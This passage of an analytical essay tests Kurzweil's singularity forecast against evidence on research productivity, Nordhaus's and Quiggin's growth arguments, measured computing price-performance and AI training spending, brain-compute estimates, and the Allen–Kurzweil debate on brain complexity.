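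The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields and in medicine. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so productivity growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of about 41, or by half every thirteen years.

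These results contradict the assumption in Kurzweil's growth equations that a given input always adds to knowledge in the same proportion. They don't contradict his second feedback loop, since he expected resources to grow. But the number of researchers can't keep growing eighteen-fold every few decades unless machines can do the research. Even then, ideas may keep getting harder to find. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that this is probably happening in AI research too.

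The decline depends on measuring progress in percentages. Each doubling of a chip's transistor count adds as many transistors as all the earlier doublings together, so the number added per researcher has soared. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because economic growth theory does, and because a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth in the standard models they were testing. Someone who prefers to measure absolute gains could accept all their figures and still say that progress has accelerated.

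A second line of evidence is that research has become less disruptive on average, by one citation measure. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents using an index that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work, and low if they cite both. Average scores for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, and those for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90 per cent between 1980 and 2010. The average fell because the number of less disruptive works grew while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed about the same.

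In *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) disputed the finding. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest score, since no later paper can cite it together with its references. Older papers are more likely to have no recorded references, often because the database is incomplete. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they adjust for the problem. Other critics point out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers scores even if research has not changed. The dispute makes the index weak evidence in either direction, but Bloom and colleagues' results do not depend on the index.

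### Nordhaus's tests

If technology as a whole were accelerating, the effect should eventually appear in the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what signs to look for. His central point is that production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information, so cheap computing transforms growth only if it can replace those other inputs.

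Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity between computers and labour is below 1, the share of firms' spending that goes to computers falls as computers get cheaper, and labour, which grows slowly, eventually limits growth. If the elasticity is above 1, that share rises. In Nordhaus's model, computers then eventually produce nearly everything, including more computers, and growth becomes double exponential, but output never becomes infinite. Nordhaus therefore defines the economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year.

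In one simulation he held labour constant, let computer technology improve by 10 per cent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Labour's share of income shrank towards zero, but wages rose enormously because the economy grew so fast. Growth accelerates through substitution even though, as the economist Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* on his blog Overcoming Bias, the rate of innovation never changes.

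Nordhaus also examined whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products that were rapidly becoming cheaper, which would raise average growth towards the growth rate of those industries. American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929 showed a slight shift the other way, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then applied six tests to production, using American data up to about 2015.

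| Test | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | The ratio fell slowly from 1960 | Negative |
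| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but computer equipment's share had recently fallen | Positive |
| Is unmeasured progress in information technology raising productivity in other industries? | No broad rise | Negative |

The last test addresses the claim that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If firms were getting much better computers than the statistics recorded, industries that use them should have shown unexplained productivity gains, but they did not. The test doesn't cover free services that people enjoy at home.

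For the two positive tests, Nordhaus calculated how long the trends would take to reach the levels at which growth becomes explosive in his model. Capital's share of income would reach 80 per cent in about 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to reach its level. These dates are less certain than the test results because he extended past trends at a steady rate, whereas in his model the shift to capital speeds up as computers accumulate.

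More recent productivity figures do not change the second result. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but it was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier. Quarterly figures vary widely, and even 4.9 per cent is one-fourth of Nordhaus's threshold. According to *AI's phony war?*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both projected in 2026 that the economy would grow by under 2 per cent a year for the next decade. Goldman Sachs expected just over 2 per cent. These forecasts mostly extend past trends, so they can't show that growth won't accelerate.

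### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin had made a similar argument about demand in 2005, first in a blog post, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, and then in a review of Kurzweil's book, *Singularity draft review*. He thought that progress outside computing had become very slow, and that only the growth of computing power was worth taking seriously. His copy of the book took six weeks to reach Australia, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day, although he could download many other books in minutes.

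He saw two ways it could affect the economy. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would then shrink to nothing. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each would then grow as fast as computing. In communications, he wrote, technical progress had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990. His own example, from modems of 2,400 bits a second to megabit broadband in fifteen years, implies growth closer to 50 per cent a year if broadband means one megabit, which is still a large jump.

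The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how much more of it people buy as the price falls. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, spending rises by half, and computing takes a larger share of the economy. If they buy only 50 per cent more, spending falls by a quarter. Steady growth of around 3 per cent continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. In 2005 he judged it to be a little above 1. He doubted that the singularity was near, but unlike most critics he would not rule out a great acceleration.

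Quiggin reissued the review on 19 October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. He republished it on 29 November in a post that reused the "knife-edge" title and applied the argument to AI. He wrote that the elasticity had been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy had stayed roughly constant. If superintelligent agents arrived, AI would take over the economy. Otherwise it would transform a few activities, such as coding and mathematics, but leave most others unchanged, and investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible, but thought nobody could be sure.

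### Why growth could still rise sharply

The best reply to Nordhaus and Quiggin is that their evidence comes from machines that could do only some of the work. In Nordhaus's own example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes the need for pilots. The past elasticity near 1 reflects the many tasks that computers could not do, and it might not hold for machines that can do all of them.

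Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, developed this argument in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), an article translated from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He compares the economy to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks depend on one another, so those that still need people hold back the rest. If a project takes 100 hours of human work and machines take over 90 of them at no cost, output per hour of human work rises tenfold. If machines then take over nine of the remaining ten hours, it rises tenfold again. Much of the gain comes at the end, so slow growth during partial automation is weak evidence about growth when automation is nearly complete.

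American income per head has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Jones thinks AI could raise growth above 5 per cent if it eventually automates nearly all the weak links, though this could take decades. He has a financial interest in the subject because he joined the AI company Anthropic as a paid employee in June 2026. The company first approached him after he had finished the article.

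People in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30 per cent or more. Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), who cite these forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline, which is more than double what the official forecasters expect but still far below Nordhaus's threshold.

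Income per head also gives a rough check on Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress. It is a crude measure of technology, but it is broad and has a long record. The long-run growth rate is 2 per cent, so one year of progress at the rate of 2000 is a gain equal to 2 per cent of income in 2000. Growth of 2 per cent a year throughout the twenty-first century would bring about 310 such years, and growth of 5 per cent would bring about 6,500. To reach 20,000, income would have to rise to about 400 times its level in 2000. If income has grown by 2 per cent a year since then, it would now have to grow by nearly 8 per cent a year for the rest of the century to reach that level by 2100.

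## Computing power per dollar, forecast and measured

The second premise of the forecast is that a fixed sum of money buys ever more computing power. Kurzweil published an equation for this trend that gives a value for every year, so it is the easiest part of his forecast to check.

The equation covers more than Moore's law, which concerns only the number of transistors on a chip. For decades, smaller transistors also ran faster and used less power, so engineers could add more of them and raise the speed without overheating the chip. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended around 2004, according to *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023). Engineers kept adding transistors after that, but clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes each second) stalled.

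Chip makers responded by putting several processors on each chip, which helps only when programmers can divide the work among them. In Coyle and Hampton's data, the time needed for a single task fell more slowly after about 2005, but the number of tasks a machine could finish in a given time kept growing at the old rate until about 2015.

The clock-speed forecast in Kurzweil's 2005 book used a 2002 industry projection, and actual speeds fell well short of it, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. But Kurzweil put most weight on price-performance, which improves whenever calculation becomes cheaper, whether through smaller transistors, better designs or cheaper manufacturing.

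### A century of machines in one equation

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last, so he called it the fifth paradigm. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow as the sixth paradigm.

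On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil found that his machines curved upwards instead, because the doubling time had shortened over the century. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the curve he fitted to them:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The fraction 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, so the first term in the exponent starts at 6 in 1900 and grows 3.4-fold each century. In 1900, S is therefore 10^(6 − 11), or one calculation about every 28 hours. In 2026, the first term is 6 × 3.4^1.26, or 28.04. Subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 17.04, so S is about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second.

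| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2005 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 13.6 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 10.9 months |
| 2025 | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 10.7 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |

Kurzweil predicted from the curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, by around 2023. He expected one cent to buy the same amount by 2037, and $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, enough to match the whole human race, by 2049.

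The main text of the same book gives a different schedule. According to AI Impacts, it puts 10¹⁷ for $1,000 in the early 2030s, several years later than the equation does, and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, a few years earlier than the equation does. Testing the equation therefore tests only the most precise of his forecasts.

### What counts as a calculation

Computers store numbers as strings of bits. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Neural networks work well enough with coarse numbers, so chip designers include special circuits that do a great many low-precision calculations at once. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit precision as its standard, but notes that modern AI training usually runs at lower precision, which is faster.

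The low-precision figures are the fairer comparison for Kurzweil's forecast. In his 2001 essay, he used the same equation and explained that the values from 2000 onwards assumed the kind of calculation a neural network needs, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional calculation.

The next table compares the curve with chips on sale in 2023 and 2025. The 2023 prices and speeds come from the LessWrong forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* and its comments. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so dividing by eight gives an approximate 8-bit figure. All values are in 2005 dollars, based on a rise in American consumer prices of about 56 per cent from 2005 to 2023 and 65 per cent from 2005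 to 2025.

| Chip | Precision | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Times below the curve | Year the curve reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, consumer, 2023 | 32-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 90 | 2017 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, consumer, 2023 | 32-bit | 8.1 × 10¹³ | 130 | 2016 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, consumer, 2023 | 8-bit | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 17 | 2019 |
| Nvidia H100, data centre, 2023 | 32-bit | 3.4 × 10¹² | 3,100 | 2012 |
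| Nvidia H100, data centre, 2023 | 8-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 110 | 2017 |
| Google TPU v5e, data centre, 2023 | 8-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 80 | 2017 |
| Nvidia GB300, data centre, 2025 | 8-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 170 | 2018 |
| Google TPU v6e, data centre, 2025 | 8-bit | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ | 70 | 2019 |

Every chip is below the curve, but how far below depends heavily on what counts as a calculation. The RTX 4090 is 130 times below it in 32-bit calculations but only 17 times below in 8-bit ones. Nvidia also advertises twice that 8-bit speed for networks in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, which would put it about 8 times below. The worst result, the H100 at 32 bits, isn't a fair test because Nvidia designed that chip for low-precision work.

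The most generous count treats an operation on a single bit as a whole calculation. Even by that count, the average AI chip bought at the end of 2025 would provide only about 1/22 of the computing power per dollar that the curve gives for that year.

The comparison also favours the chips because their speeds are theoretical peaks that real programs rarely reach, and their prices cover only a chip or card, whereas Kurzweil plotted whole computers. Google's chips look especially cheap because their prices are estimates, and Epoch AI's figure for the v6e is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not what an outside customer would pay.

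The curve rises so steeply that these large shortfalls amount to modest delays. A chip 100 times below the curve is about six or seven years late. The delay matters mainly because hardware is now falling further behind the curve.

### How fast price-performance is rising

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power per dollar of all AI chips sold grew by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). The forecast curve rises by about 120 per cent a year, so the factor by which measured computing power per dollar falls short of the forecast grows by nearly half every year.

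Three years is a short period, and growth within it was uneven. Price-performance barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. But longer comparisons give the same rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, which works out at a doubling every 1.7 years. AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) found a tenfold rise every 5.6 years for computers in general, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

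The LessWrong post defends the original curve, arguing that a few recent years capture only one paradigm, which follows an S-curve, and that a new paradigm could restore the older, faster trend. On that view, price-performance might rise about 1,000-fold between 2023 and 2030, compared with roughly tenfold if growth stays exponential. By the end of 2025, price-performance had risen 2.5-fold on Epoch AI's figures, while Kurzweil's equation required about eightfold.

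The post also describes the RX 7600 as essentially on trend, although its computing power per dollar is about 90 times lower than the equation predicts. Both descriptions are understandable, because the curve rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, and a gap of two powers of ten looks like ordinary scatter on a chart covering that range.

A commenter on the post who had worked as a chip designer pointed out that gains in computing power per dollar were slowing. On Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing hardware, the first hundredfold gain after 1997 took six years, the second took nine, and the third, ending with the RX 7600, took eleven. Coyle and Hampton also find that the cost of computing has continued to fall rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

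*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* covers the same succession of machines as Kurzweil, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and also finds acceleration over the twentieth century. Its appendix proposes a mechanism that can produce growth faster than exponential but can also produce exponential or slower growth, so past acceleration is a weak reason to expect more.

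The sixth paradigm has arrived only in part. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but according to lecture slides from Stanford, building a single chip in three dimensions "isn't practical" because of the processing steps involved. Much of the recent gain came from specialised circuits and from storing numbers in fewer bits. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds that AI chips' speed at a fixed 16-bit precision grew by 36 per cent a year, and that new number formats added further improvements. Shortening numbers can't help for long, since designers can halve an 8-bit number only three times before they reach a single bit.

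### Kurzweil's own later figures

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book appeared. His equation gives a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times the increase he reports.

Kurzweil also now describes the trend differently. In 2001 he stressed that the machines did not form a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The new book calls the line "roughly straight", and in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) he called it "absolutely straight". A straight line on such a graph means ordinary exponential growth, so he is no longer describing a double exponential.

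His later figures allow a rough check. In the interview he gave 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar for 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine on his chart, which ends in 2023. According to the book, a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing power as it did around 1959. The next table shows the doubling times these numbers imply.

| Period | 2005 equation | Kurzweil's later figures |
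|---|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | 27 months | 18 months |
| 1959–2005 | 18 months | 20 months |
| 2005–2023 | 12 months | 16 months |

These values depend on the machines chosen at each end, and 16 months is a little shorter than the values for the earlier periods. But they don't show the steady shortening that the equation describes.

Kurzweil still says the forecast is on schedule. He told Science Friday that matching human abilities would take about a trillion calculations per second, which he expected by 2029. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the unit on his chart, price-performance would reach that level in about 2027 at his rate and 2028 at Epoch AI's, starting from 135 billion in 2023. According to The Singju Post's transcript of one of his talks, a newer Nvidia chip reaches half a trillion.

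The lack of double-exponential growth matters much more for the 2045 forecast. His threshold is a billion times all human brain power. At the trillion dollars a year of spending he assumed, reaching it requires 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months, that would happen in about 2075, and at Epoch AI's rate it would take until the 2090s. Spending ten times as much would bring the 2075 date forward by only four or five years.

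### Spending filled the gap

Companies trained much larger AI models than gains in price-performance alone would have allowed, because they spent far more money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training grew 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the estimated fivefold growth, though the figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

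From 2020 to 2026, growth of 49 per cent a year in computing power per dollar would have made computing about 11 times cheaper. Kurzweil predicted a factor of about 100. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 10,000, so the amount available to the leading companies has grown faster than he predicted, although the amount that $1,000 buys has grown more slowly.

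Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to worldwide spending on AI chips of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending roughly tripled in 2024 and grew by about 60 per cent in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Better software has also lowered the price of a given AI result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. That cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year, faster than Kurzweil's curve. The decline reflects more efficient algorithms and economic forces as well as cheaper hardware, so it doesn't show that a forecast about hardware was right. It does mean that slower hardware progress need not slow AI by the same amount. However,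 much of the progress in the highest scores came from models that cost more to run.

### How long spending can keep rising

Price-performance can keep improving on a fixed budget, but growth in spending is limited by the money available. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, they would rise 150-fold in four years, from $1 billion to $150 billion for a training run. Total spending on AI chips grew much more slowly than that in 2025. Spending on the largest training runs can grow faster than the total for a while, but only until those runs use all the chips.

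Power is another constraint. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI puts the largest sites at close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and estimates that a site that size takes about two years to build. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That would be about two and a half times Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026, but fivefold annual growth would multiply the computing used in training runs by six and a half over the same 14 months. To sustain that growth, companies would have to train for longer, connect several sites or devote more of each site to a single model. Epoch AI still thinks the trends look set to continue through 2030.

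Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, so lower prices could relieve some of the pressure on budgets. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that ordinary competition could cut the price of computing tenfold. The former chip designer replied, citing Nvidia's accounts, that the company had $61 billion of revenue in the year to January 2024 and spent $17 billion on production and $9 billion on research. Charging only enough to cover those two costs would have cut its prices by a little more than half. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, had almost no profit to give up. Lower margins would therefore reduce prices only once, and by much less than is needed to make up the shortfall from Kurzweil's curve.

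### Whether Kurzweil predicted this

Kurzweil's second feedback loop is that success attracts investment, and in that broad sense he was right. Useful AI systems brought in money, which paid for more computers and more capable systems. His calculation for 2045 also multiplied price-performance by total spending, so it depended on spending as well as cheaper chips.

He expected spending to grow much more slowly, though. According to AI Impacts' summary of the book's main text, he put world spending on computation at over $100 billion a year in 2005 and expected it to reach $1 trillion by 2030. That is about 10 per cent growth a year, whereas spending on AI chips alone grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025. His dated milestones also concern the computing power anyone could buy for $1,000, so they do not account for the few companies that reached the frontier by spending enormous sums on individual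 models.

The equations behind the double exponential make the growth rate of price-performance proportional to spending, so a fivefold increase in spending should make price-performance grow five times as fast. Spending on AI chips has surged, but their price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, the same pace as in the longer comparison from 2016. Kurzweil could answer that his model refers to all spending on computing, which the book's appendix put at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, and that AI chips are a fairly small addition to it. In that case, the AI boom isn't evidence for the loop that was supposed to make price-performance accelerate.

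## From computing power to human-level intelligence

The third premise of the forecast is that once computers match the brain's computing power, human-level software will follow without a long delay. Testing this premise requires an estimate of the brain's computing power and an explanation of where the software would come from. Estimates range from about 10¹³ to 10²¹ calculations per second. Kurzweil expected neuroscience to supply much of the software, but his best-known critics thought neuroscience was advancing far too slowly for that.

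### Estimating the brain's computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve carries about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or movements in one patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, assumed ten images a second and about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

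100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴.

Multiplying by volume is the weak step. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would give a factor of 1,000 and a total of 10¹² instructions per second. He had scaled by neuron count in an earlier estimate, which he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and got 10¹³. The volume-based estimate also assumes very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

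Kurzweil gave two figures in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He put a functional simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does without copying every cell, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A simulation that captures the important behaviour of every neuron and connection needs more:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 10² transactions per second × 10³ calculations per transaction = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

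The third factor, 100 firings a second, looks high, because neurons average closer to one. Using 1 instead lowers the total to 10¹⁷. Kurzweil based his forecast dates on the functional estimate, 10¹⁶.

The most thorough estimate came later, from Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One adds up the work of the brain's signalling and learning mechanisms and gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Another scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did. The other two set limits based on the brain's energy use and the rate at which its parts can communicate. In the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software,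 and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

Vinge had reported a similar spread of opinion in 1993. At a workshop the year before, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. If so, Vinge warned, the hardware of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. The fastest computers then performed about 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ calculations per second, so this would put the brain at 10²⁰ or 10²¹, near Carlsmith's upper figure. Vinge thought the singularity might never happen in this case, because hardware would stop improving once its design became too hard for people and no machine could take over.

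### What the spread means in years

A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. Bostrom noted in 1997 that the doubling time for processors had fallen to eighteen months and perhaps to twelve, and Kurzweil assumed about a year. Epoch AI's measurements of recent AI chips show computing power per dollar doubling every 1.7 years. The table shows how long it would take, on a fixed budget, to get from Moravec's figure to each of the others.

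| Estimate | Calculations per second | Delay if power doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, by volume | 10¹⁴ | none | none |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 3 years | 6 years |
| Kurzweil, functional | 10¹⁶ | 7 years | 11 years |
| Kurzweil, detailed | 10¹⁹ | 17 years | 28 years |
| Carlsmith, upper figure | 10²¹ | 23 years | 40 years |

The units are not quite the same, since an instruction, a calculation and an operation on decimal numbers involve different amounts of work, but this matters little when the figures differ so much.

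Kurzweil could reasonably treat a thousandfold error as minor, because yearly doubling would make up for it in ten years. At the measured rate, that would take seventeen years, longer than the sixteen he left between human-level machines and the singularity.

Some of this hardware now exists. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s. He was right by his estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second, since a graphics card with that peak speed could be bought in 2023 for $1,000 in 2005 money. The Colossus 2 data centre has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at 16-bit precision, for a total above 10²¹. Peak speed overstates a data centre's usable power, since moving data between chips takes time, but a lack of raw computing power is no longer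 a convincing reason to think human-level AI is impossible.

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines with the same 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, two or three decades after the hardware became cheap. Computing power alone does not make a machine as intelligent as a person, and he did not expect it to.

### Brain scanning as a source of software

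In *The Singularity*, a talk for the online science magazine Edge, Kurzweil granted that without the right software, a computer as powerful as the brain would be just "an extremely fast calculator". But he argued that knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. He expected better scanners to show how each brain region works and engineers to turn these findings into algorithms, so the law of accelerating returns would apply to software as well as chips. His book's appendix called knowledge of human intelligence "a primary source" of the software of intelligence.

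One of his examples was a computer model of human hearing that performed much like people on standard listening tests and could pick out a voice from background noise. In 2002 he called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the whole brain within twenty-five years, or by 2027.

A few working models of brain regions show that reverse engineering is possible. They are weak evidence of how fast it will proceed, because researchers naturally begin with the regions that are easiest to study. Unlike price-performance, understanding of the brain also has no unit of measurement. Scanner resolution can double every few years without understanding growing at the same rate.

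### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this part of the forecast in October 2011. Allen and Greaves, in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, accepted that a singularity might happen one day but not by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps, which come to this:

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware.
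2. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building an equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists will not understand the brain well enough by 2045.
4. Duplicating a brain requires much of the same understanding, because a scan shows the parts without showing how they behave.
5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and is not speeding up enough to do so by 2045.

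Their main reason for the third step is the "complexity brake", which they thought also slowed AI research. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories, so each advance makes the next one harder. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. They also pointed out that discoveries come irregularly. For example, the discovery that the adult brain can rewire itself followed no schedule, and it changed what neuroscientists thought they knew.

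The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether the premises are true. AI Impacts complained that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of progress in either field. Without one, we can't tell whether thirty-four years is enough, even if we know that progress is slow and there is far to go.

Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that understanding is unnecessary, because scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, had already argued by analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. They were probably right about simulation, but the example also shows what is wrong with their fifth step. Engineers built aeroplanes without simulating birds, and aeroplanes fly without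 flapping or repairing themselves as birds do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses this as its main argument against inferring from the brain's complexity that AI must be far away.

### How much information the genome holds

Kurzweil replied the same month in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his book. He also defended his law by comparing it to thermodynamics. He argued that technology as a whole is highly predictable even though individual projects are not, just as a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison works best for price-performance, which averages many small improvements. It is much less persuasive for brain science if, as Allen and Greaves held, progress there depends on a few large discoveries.

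Allen and Greaves had written as if every structure in the brain were a separate problem. Kurzweil's stronger reply, given at length in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), was that this is impossible because the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome that produces it.

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and in *One Half an Argument*, a reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil estimated that 23 million bytes of useful information remain after compression. At other times he said 12 million or 50 million. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Each can lead to any of 100 billion neurons, so recording its destination takes about 37 bits. Recording all of them would take more than 400 trillion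 bytes, over half a million times the size of the uncompressed genome.

The genome therefore has to specify general rules that cells apply repeatedly, rather than each individual connection, and chance and learning determine the rest. Kurzweil thought the cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about a billion copies of a basic pattern-recognising mechanism. Moravec had similarly reasoned that the brain begins as largely regular structures, which learning then trims.

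This is a good argument against the idea that the brain is endlessly complicated, but it does not show that anyone will find the rules soon. A short description can be very hard to work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet after centuries of study nobody has found the best way to play. The genome also depends on the chemistry of a living cell to turn its code into tissue, so the code alone is not a readable plan. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), Kurzweil and the biologist P. Z. Myers, one of his harshest critics, agreed that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome and that researchers have to examine the brain itself. Researchers therefore still face the complexity brake, though with some assurance that the problem is finite.

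### Searle and Penrose

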